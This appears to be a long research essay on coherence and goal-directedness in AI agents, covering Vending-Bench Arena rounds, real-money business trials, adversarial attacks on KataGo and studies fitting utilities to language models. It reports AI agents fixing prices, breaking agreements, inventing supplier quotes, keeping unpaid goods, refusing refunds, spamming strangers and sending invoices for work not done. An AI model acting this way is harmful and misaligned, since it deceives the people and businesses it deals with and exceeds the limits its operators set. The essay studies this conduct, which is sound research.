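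Andon Labs presents the benchmark as a test of long-term coherence, meaning the ability to stay organized and effective over thousands of steps. Coherence depends partly on memory. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes. The model earned more when the testers reduced its reasoning effort. Andon Labs attributes this to long reasoning filling the context window, the text the model can take in at once, which forces the program to condense earlier events more often. At the highest setting, Opus 4.8 went through more than twice as many of these condensations. An agent that forgets its plan may therefore seem to have conflicting goals when it needs more memory.

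Vending-Bench Arena adds rivals by having several models each run a vending machine at the same location. The models can email each other, trade goods and send money. Andon Labs scores each one separately. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a slightly lower price can win most of the sales.

### Cartels and undercutting

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a price cartel in the Arena, as Futurism reported. According to the website Claude World, the other members were Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cartel agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Opus 4.6 also got a 40 percent discount from a supplier by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, although it was also buying from others.

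GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in a competition in April. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* credits the win to lower prices. It describes GPT-5.5 as "basically clean", whereas Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said in the article that Claude models "love to do price cartels".

Together, these two habits can hurt the agent that organizes a cartel. Suppose three sellers agree on $2.50 and a fourth charges $2.40. The fourth gets most of the customers and earns nearly the cartel's margin on each sale. A seller that stays out of a cartel therefore gains more from it than its members do, and an agent that persuades two rivals to raise prices may be helping a third rival.

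The next two rounds fit this pattern, although Andon Labs does not report whether the models made their money that way. In May, Opus 4.8 lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In June, Claude Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in the June round's five games. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did.

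Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, so some of its cartels may reflect the number of emails it sent. However, its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten.

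### The July round and a misplaced number

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, competed in the Arena. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle at the start, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

The Japanese news site TechFeed gives a fuller account, drawn from other press coverage. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. They could report each other to management, which never intervened. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it to management, then matched the lower price. Sol then asked management to punish Opus 5. Later, Opus 5 offered a truce while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting on its most profitable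 products. It also broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not mention it for a week. By the end, Opus 5 had broken 11 agreements, compared with 2 for Sol and 1 for Kimi K3.

Andon Labs lists $11,181.87 as Opus 5's average over five solo runs, in which it had no rivals to deceive. Several outlets reported that Opus 5 won a competition with this amount. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives it as the highest average balance of the three competitors, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* calls it a record for a year of competitive operation. In the Arena, where the models did compete, TechFeed reports that Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 last with about $3,200.

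After the correction, the results no longer support the conclusion that the agent which broke the most promises made the most money, but they don't establish the opposite either. The average solo balances for Sol and Opus 5 have margins of error of $1,338 and $2,094, so chance could easily produce a $400 gap in the Arena.

It is also unclear whether breaking the agreement was more profitable than keeping it. In a hypothetical market of 300 bottles a day, three sellers charging the agreed price each sell 100 bottles and earn $65. If one drops its price to $2.14, it might sell all 300 and earn $192, which is $127 more. But if its rivals then cut prices until nobody earns anything, it loses the $65 a day it would have earned, which wipes out the extra profit within two days. As in Keppo and colleagues' model, an agent judged on a whole year's profit has a reason to keep the agreement, unless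 it expects its rivals to respond slowly or to cheat first.

### September: less collusion, more lying to suppliers

Later models behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers four Arena games and six solo runs per model.

| Model | Solo balance | Arena balance | Arena as share of solo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
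| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |

Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. Sol and Grok did not collude either, but they and Opus 5.5 all deceived their suppliers.

Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. In another run, it multiplied its real purchase prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as months of past invoices from a distributor it had used for about three weeks.

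GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes, lied to rivals and turned down most refund requests.

### Did ruthless tactics pay?

| Round | Result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 competed on price; Opus 4.7 engaged in deception and price-fixing |
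| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but Andon Labs found no deception |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat Fable 5 | Fable 5 started every cartel |
| July | Sol $7,400, Opus 5 $7,000, Kimi K3 $3,200 | Broken agreements: 2, 11 and 1 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | All lied to suppliers; none colluded |

In each of these rounds, the winner was not the model most eager to collude. But the table gives little support to a rule that honesty wins, since Opus 4.7 beat the better-behaved Opus 4.8, and the winner in September kept goods it hadn't paid for.

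The samples are also small. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games, but if three equally good models played four games, there would be a one-in-three chance that one of them won at least three. GPT-6 Sol's solo lead makes luck a less likely explanation. The rounds are not independent either, because GPT-5.5 accounts for three of the five results.

Differences in skill explain much of the rest, since Opus 4.8 made errors that an honest agent could have avoided. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, left its machine half empty, and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 could negotiate. It also charged more than its rivals for a Coke and kept the price up after sales stopped, reasoning about "premium positioning".

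The solo runs help separate misconduct from skill. GPT-6 Astra, which according to Andon Labs never lied, has the highest solo balance, $15,515. Opus 5.5 earned 17 percent less in its solo runs than Opus 5. Giving up cartels can't have caused that drop, because a solo agent has nobody to collude with.

Lying to suppliers is a more plausible source of profit. A fake quote that lowers the price of a soda from $1.35 to $1.00 saves 26 percent on every can, and the suppliers, like the client in Ying and colleagues' bidding contests, have no good way to check the quote. GPT-6 Astra's score shows that a model can succeed without lying, but a model that lies may still earn more than it would have honestly. Andon Labs could measure this by running one model against copies of itself and instructing half of them never to state a false price.

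### Rules that hold and rules that give way

The agents in all of these runs were told to make a profit, so an agent that broke a rule for profit was also following its instructions. The runs still show which rules agents broke, and when.

In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "off the table" and called it unethical and illegal, even in a simulation. Later in that run, when rivals were undercutting it penny by penny, it reasoned that an agreement could pass as market stabilization and proposed one. This matches the third sign, because the model dropped its rule once following it became a disadvantage. Yet Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than on how much harm it does.

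Opus 4.8 turned down some proposals to collude because it suspected the simulation might penalize collusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, gave ethical reasons for refusing. In the July round, Opus 5 rejected one price floor because it might violate American antitrust law, but it also proposed that the sellers stick to different products, and the same law can forbid dividing a market this way.

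A single-minded profit maximizer could show some of this unevenness if it expected punishment for some acts and not for others. That explanation works less well for Opus 5.5, which refused every cartel but invented quotes and denied refunds. Its conduct looks more like the shard picture, in which separate rules differ in strength. Defeat in the Arena didn't make Opus 5.5 stricter than Opus 5 about cartels, because the Arena neither copies nor retrains the models it scores.

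The setting also matters. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had just reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models on the company's own standard tests. Those tests did not combine a profit motive, rivals and weak supervision. Opus 5 may therefore pursue different goals in different contexts, or it may consistently do what the prompt rewards.

A third possibility is that the models treat the Arena as a game. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". According to TechFeed, Petersson replied that nobody has shown that models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

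### Businesses with real money

Two experiments tested agents in the real world instead of a simulation. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned any revenue.

Some of these agents behaved worse toward real people than the vending agents did toward simulated ones. Qwen 3.8 sent so much unsolicited email that its providers blocked it, and it then sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. Both agents ignored ordinary constraints and earned nothing from these tactics. Almost every agent also chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours without a break, which does not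 fit a single-minded pursuit of profit.

In December, Andon Labs ran a stricter contest, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, a debit card and web hosting, and could create further agents (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned cold outreach, which excluded the tactics Qwen and Grok had used, and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

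| Model | Sales, five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything, having spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that did nothing would have ranked above all 15 businesses.

Selection with short rounds can favor thrift even when everyone involved wants large profits. If Andon Labs had copied the five businesses with the smallest losses, it would have copied four of Astra's and one of Fable's, none of which had made a sale. Repeated often enough, that procedure would produce agents that spend as little as possible. The token market of Pilgrim and colleagues favored brevity in much the same way. Judging the businesses after a year instead of 77 hours might reverse the ranking, because advertising and product development cost money before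 they bring any in.

### Death and reproduction without evolution

Threatening agents with elimination is not selection. *Andon Labs*, a page in an unofficial guide to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the model's Arena prompt, which contained a threat to shut down underperforming agents after a year. Mythos Preview went on to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. The threat may have encouraged this, but if so, it influenced the model through its instructions. The company Andon Labs could test for this effect by running the model with and without the threat.

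Other simulated worlds let agents starve, or reproduce once they have gathered enough resources. These worlds meet two of Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection if some agents act differently and leave more offspring. The third condition, heredity, often fails. When every agent runs the same model with the same instructions, the differences between agents come from luck and circumstances, which their offspring don't inherit.

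In a hypothetical population of 100 agents, 30 share food and 70 hoard it. Each sharer leaves one offspring, each hoarder leaves two, and the parents die. If offspring inherit the behavior, 30 of the next 170 agents share, or 18 percent, and the share falls to 10 percent in the generation after that. If each newborn's behavior instead comes from the same language model, which outputs sharing 30 percent of the time, then about 30 percent of every generation shares, however few offspring the sharers leave. In Lande's equation, G, the heritable variance, is zero, so the average stays the same however strong the selection.

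Behavior in such a world can still shift in one direction without selection. As the population grows, food becomes scarce, and every agent may respond by hoarding more. Hoarding would then rise over the generations, just as it could under selection. Biologists distinguish these causes with common garden experiments, in which they raise organisms from different populations under identical conditions. The equivalent here is to put a founder and a late descendant in the same uncrowded world. If they behave alike, the population has adjusted to its circumstances without evolving.

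Differences between agents become heritable if parents pass on something that varies, such as a rewritten prompt or their memories, or if the population mixes different models, as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments.

### Good markets and poor traders

The results of an agent economy don't directly show how rational the traders are, because many other things contribute to them. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is an example. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then bargained on each person's behalf.

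Participants had ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well the agents understood the participants' preferences. The agents ordered 61 percent of pairs of books as the people they represented did, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The agents traded well, but the market allocated the books poorly, mainly because the agents knew too little about those people. When Anthropic reran the markets dozens of times, changing the model affected an agent's bargaining results more than changing its instructions.

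Markets can also allocate goods efficiently without skilled traders, as Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). They replaced the human traders in a double auction, where buyers and sellers call out prices and trade whenever two offers cross, with programs that made random offers. The programs had no memory, did not learn and did not seek profit. Their only restriction was a budget constraint, which kept buyers from paying more than a good was worth to them and sellers from charging less than their cost. These markets captured nearly all of the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets of people did. Without the constraint, markets of random traders captured considerably less.

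A small example shows why the constraint matters so much. Three buyers value a good at $10, $8 and $5, and three sellers can supply it for $2, $4 and $7. The best outcome matches the first two buyers with the first two sellers, for a total gain of $18 − $6 = $12. If everyone makes random offers within their limits until no further trade is possible, the traders either reach that outcome or all three buyers and all three sellers trade, for a gain of $23 − $13 = $10 regardless of who trades with whom. Random offers therefore capture at least 83 percent of the possible gain here.

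Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random traders bring prices close to the competitive level only under some patterns of supply and demand. Total gains also don't show who received them. A random trader can easily sell for $3 what a patient one would have sold for $6. Selection on each trader's own profit would remove the random traders, even though their presence would barely affect the efficiency of the whole market.

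The same caution applies to the Arena. Agents that reason about their rivals over a whole year should end up with prices near cost, but so would a short program that always charges one cent less than the cheapest competitor and never less than its costs. Individual choices distinguish reasoning agents from simple programs more readily. For example, a random trader offered the same trade twice under the same conditions may accept it once and refuse it once.

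## Direct tests of coherence in trained agents

Several research groups have tested the consistency of trained agents directly, separately from how much they win or earn. Some set agents against opponents unlike any in training. Others asked language models to choose between hundreds of pairs of outcomes, or gave them the same task dozens of times. The results can seem contradictory, largely because the tests measure different things.

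### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of it than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a public Go program that plays far above human level, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position, and a search looks ahead along the promising moves. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of future positions the program examines before each move.

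Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It resembles an exploiter in AlphaStar's league, except that KataGo was frozen and couldn't learn from its losses. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could feed the network any position but couldn't inspect its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to a superhuman player, so Wang and colleagues started it against an early version of KataGo. They switched to later versions as the adversary's win rate rose, and then gave KataGo more search.

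The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo trained with, an area doesn't count as territory while enemy stones remain in it, even hopeless ones. The adversary left a few such stones in areas KataGo controlled, and KataGo passed before removing them. This worked in 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

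They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. It found a different weakness, which the unpatched program also had.

| KataGo's search per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None (patched) | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits (patched) | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

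At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

The new adversary lures KataGo into building a connected loop of stones around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the loop from the outside. A human player would see the danger and save the loop, but KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the last move. The loop is so large that losing it decides the game. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions that differed by one stone, which either closed the loop or left it open. The activity differed clearly in a few channels at layer 26, and later training against the attack changed the same channels.

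KataGo beats professional Go players, professionals beat human amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues argued that such cycles shrink among strong players. This cycle doesn't refute them, because the adversary is weak by ordinary standards, but it shows that a top-ranked program can lose to a specialist from near the bottom of the ranking.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

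### Defenses against known attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such loops. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others. One was a nine-round arms race, in which they trained the defender against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved defender. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained new attackers against each defense.

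| Defense | New attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from loop positions, to December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| Self-play from loop positions, to May 2024 | A larger, oblong loop | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine-round arms race | A long loop, with many stones left open to capture | 81% at 512 visits |
| Nine-round arms race | A loop around a very small group | 42% at 65,536 visits |

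The attacker that won 81 percent of its games was trained with less than 5 percent as much compute as the defender. The transformer also lost to loop attacks, so the weakness doesn't come from the convolutional design. There seems to be no later published defense that withstands newly trained attackers.

Each defender learned to beat the attackers it had met. A person can defend against both the old loops and the new ones with one idea, but the defenders didn't generalize from one to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. A program that plays only itself meets an opponent with the same weakness, so the opponent never exploits it. Selection likewise cannot remove a weakness that no member of the population exploits.

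### Missing goals and false beliefs

An agent can lose because it isn't trying to win, or because it is trying but misjudges the situation. If we count KataGo's estimated chance of winning as its belief, the evidence points to a false belief. Its search is designed to favor moves with a high estimated chance of winning, and in these games the estimate is badly wrong. With more search, it judges the decisive positions more accurately and loses less often. Training on loop positions also helped against the known attack, without any change to the objective. The question is harder to answer for KataGo without search, because the network then picks moves without comparing their estimated chances of winning.

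Like the trader in the money-pump argument, the adversary exploits a flaw in its opponent, but here the flaw is a mistake about the board and doesn't require KataGo's preferences to conflict. Competition may therefore eliminate an agent with perfectly consistent goals because it is wrong about something, while an inconsistent agent may survive if no competitor finds its weakness.

Human opponents found a similar weakness in the Capture the Flag agents. Jaderberg and colleagues had two professional game testers team up against a fixed pair of agents on one complex map that the agents had not trained on. The testers drew maps, studied the agents' preferred routes, and coordinated their runs to avoid them. After six hours of practice they won consistently. When the map changed with every game, as it had in the agents' training, the testers won only 25 percent of games and drew 6.3 percent.

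These defeats are harder to interpret than KataGo's. The agents couldn't learn from game to game as the testers did, so even an agent wholly devoted to winning might have kept using the same corridors, just as an agent acting out of habit would have. The agents' predictions of reward could help separate these two explanations. If the predictions stayed high while the testers carried the flag home by another route, the agents had misjudged the danger, but if the predictions fell and the agents still took the usual corridors, habit would be the better explanation.

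### One ranking for unfamiliar choices

A game has one prize, so it can't show how an agent trades one thing against another. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with agents that learned to walk to one goal object at a time. The test then puts two objects in the same room, a choice that the training never rewarded either way. With 24 objects there are 276 such pairs. If an agent's choices are coherent, 24 scores should predict all of them through the formula

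P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))),

where s_A and s_B are the two objects' scores. Suppose A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0. The agent should then choose A over B in 73 percent of trials, B over C in 73 percent, and A over C in 88 percent. The researchers fit the scores to some pairs and check them on others, which guards against a ranking that only describes the choices it came from.

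Even a perfect fit would leave some doubt about the agent's goals. For example, an agent drawn to bright colors would rank all 24 objects consistently, but repainting them would change the ranking.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the same idea to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model saw two of them, labeled A and B, and had to name the one it preferred. The researchers repeated most questions ten times and showed the options in both orders. To these choices they fit a random utility model, in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

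P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x in Φ(1), or 84 percent, of cases, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The better the fitted averages and variances predict choices not used in the fit, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

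Several measures improved as models became more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues gauged by scores on a test of general knowledge:

- The models' choices became more decisive and less dependent on how the question was put.
- Circular preferences became rare. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a circle. Choosing by coin flip would produce 25 percent.
- The utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.
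- Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

None of these models had competed for survival, so coherence can rise without selection among agents. Larger models also developed similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data.

A coherent ranking can also contain many values. In the fitted utilities for GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and the model's own well-being outweighed that of a middle-class American. These trade-offs are disturbing, but an agent that weighs lives, money and its own welfare against each other cares about more than one thing. The study therefore provides evidence about coherence but hardly any about whether agents pursue a single goal.

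Their result on delayed rewards even counts against coherence. Models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later. As models became more capable, a hyperbolic curve fit their choices better and an exponential curve fit them worse. An agent that discounts exponentially, by the γ^t of earlier sections, always ranks two future rewards the same way, but one that discounts hyperbolically can reverse its ranking as the rewards get closer. Suppose an agent values a sum A due in n months at A/(1 + 0.1n). It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in ten months, which is worth $750 to it. If both payments are 50 months further away, they are worth $167 and $214, so it prefers the larger one. Once the 50 months have passed, it prefers the $1,000 again. If it started with a claim to the $1,000, a trader could charge it to swap for the $1,500 and then charge it again to swap back.

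### Order, framing and indifference

Some models choose "A" whichever outcome has that label. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when forced to choose. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders of the options. It consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns an "always A" response into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices much better.

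The better fit supports this explanation, but the model may instead have one of Thornley's preferential gaps. A model that is indifferent between $3,000 and a car should take $3,100 over the car. If it still answers "A" in both orders at $3,100, $4,000 and $5,000, it has a gap. Averaging forced choices gives 50–50 for both indifference and a gap, but raising the sum in small steps would tell them apart.

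*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examined how order and framing affected choices between sooner and later rewards, across 30 models and ten time horizons. Order effects were concentrated at particular horizons, 20 to 50 years for the Claude family. This is roughly what the indifference account predicts, if the two options are close in value at those delays. The effects of framing are harder to explain this way. The study described the same choice in eight contexts, for example as a personal decision or with an emphasis on long-term thinking, and some contexts pushed one family of models toward the later reward and another away from it. Mazeika and colleagues found similar rankings when they reworded the question, changed the labels or added typing errors, but they ran these checks on GPT-4o and its smaller version, and a new wording is a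 milder change than a new context.

A fitted utility function is also weaker evidence of coherence when almost any chooser would have one. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a model that answers with a single token always follows a standard random utility model within that one question, because the numbers from which it draws the token behave exactly like utilities. Similarly, Shah's twitching robot maximizes some utility function whatever it does. The fit is evidence of coherence only when the same utilities predict answers to other questions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that several rankings predict such answers better than one, which would fit an agent with separate motives for separate contexts.

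Stated preferences may also have little effect on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives a model the same writing task twice, changing only whether success leads to an outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low. Judges who don't know which outcome was at stake rate the work. An agent that cared about the outcomes should try harder for the one it preferred, but the study reports a gap between the model's preferences and its behavior. Earlier work found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

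### Repeated mistakes and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and asked whether they failed in the same way each time. Their measure splits the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much individual results scatter around that average. The researchers score a whole set of tasks by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

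For coding tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each program passed. Consider two hypothetical agents whose programs each face four tests.

| | Chance of passing each test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Agent B | 75% on every test | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |

Agents A and B each fail a quarter of the tests. A always breaks the same thing, as an agent with a wrong goal might, while B breaks something different each time.

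The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions, in science questions, coding and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. Longer tasks are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent but about as accurate.

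Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend is noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

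Averaging four independent attempts would reduce agent B's variance to 0.047 and its error-incoherence to 43 percent. But averaging suits exam questions better than actions, because an agent can't average a payment it has already sent with other attempts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a reply posted online, objects that their measure is the share of error due to variance and ignores how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it almost never fails, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The coding measure illustrates the problem. With a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent that passes 99 percent of the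 time is rated 99 percent incoherent and one that always fails is rated zero.

That objection weakens comparisons between models with different success rates, but it affects the comparison of long and short attempts much less because their accuracy was similar. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments with reasoning length don't establish the conclusion, since other explanations also fit the results. For instance, confusion could cause a model to reason at length, rather than the reverse. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single number combines failures with different causes and remedies.

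The paper notes a limit that matters for competition. If the training objective differs from what people want, the resulting error is bias, which would come to dominate other errors as models become more capable. The courtroom prosecutors of Wei and colleagues may be an example, since they invented more claims when training rewarded only persuasion.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Two other measures look at an agent's pursuit of a particular goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues the goal than by assuming that it acts at random. They compare the agent with a family of imperfect optimizers π′, which choose better actions more often, and take the one that predicts the agent best:

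MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d) − log(1/n) ) ].

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, d is each decision the agent makes, and n is the number of options it had.

In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model of it is an optimizer that does the same, which predicts its choices with an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behavior is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

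MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent toward it. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, although the agent still played perfectly, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. An agent that wins because its rivals play badly would likewise score low.

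The result depends on what the observer counts as a possible goal. If the goal can be the agent's own sequence of actions, every deterministic agent gets the maximum score, including the twitching robot. The measure also covers only situations the agent encounters, so two nearly identical agents can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to different places. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* also points out conceptual and technical problems with this definition.

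Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate goal-directedness from skill. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of the agent's abilities − random result).

They estimate how well a model would do at full ability by testing each skill separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with a typical error of 10 percent. Suppose random towers average 15 centimeters, and the model's towers would average 18 if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is the whole task. If its towers actually average 17, its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it achieved 2 of the 3 centimeters it could have gained over random building. The score is relative to the model's own ability, so a model with weak skills can still score 1 if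 it uses them fully.

Everitt and colleagues tested the goal-directedness of eight models in March and April 2025. None was clearly fully goal-directed on the tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made it more goal-directed, but still not fully so. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the metric captures a real trait.

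A low score can mean that a model pursues the assigned goal weakly or that it also has another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to be brief or to finish quickly. Such a model would stop measuring early to serve that other goal. A single-minded agent has no competing goal, so this is one of the few tests that provide evidence about single-minded pursuit as well as coherence, though only for goals given in the prompt.

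### Why the results seem to conflict

An agent without any long-term goal could do well on each of these tests.

| Source | What the test asks | What could pass without a long-term goal |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Can a specialist beat the agent repeatedly? | A lookup table for a solved game |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Does one ranking predict choices between descriptions? | A ranked list that never affects actions |
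| Hägele and colleagues | Are the agent's mistakes the same each time? | A program that always gives the same wrong answer |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Does the goal predict the agent's actions? | A habit that happens to lead to the goal |
| Everitt and colleagues | Does the agent use all its skills in a larger task? | A script that always takes ten measurements |

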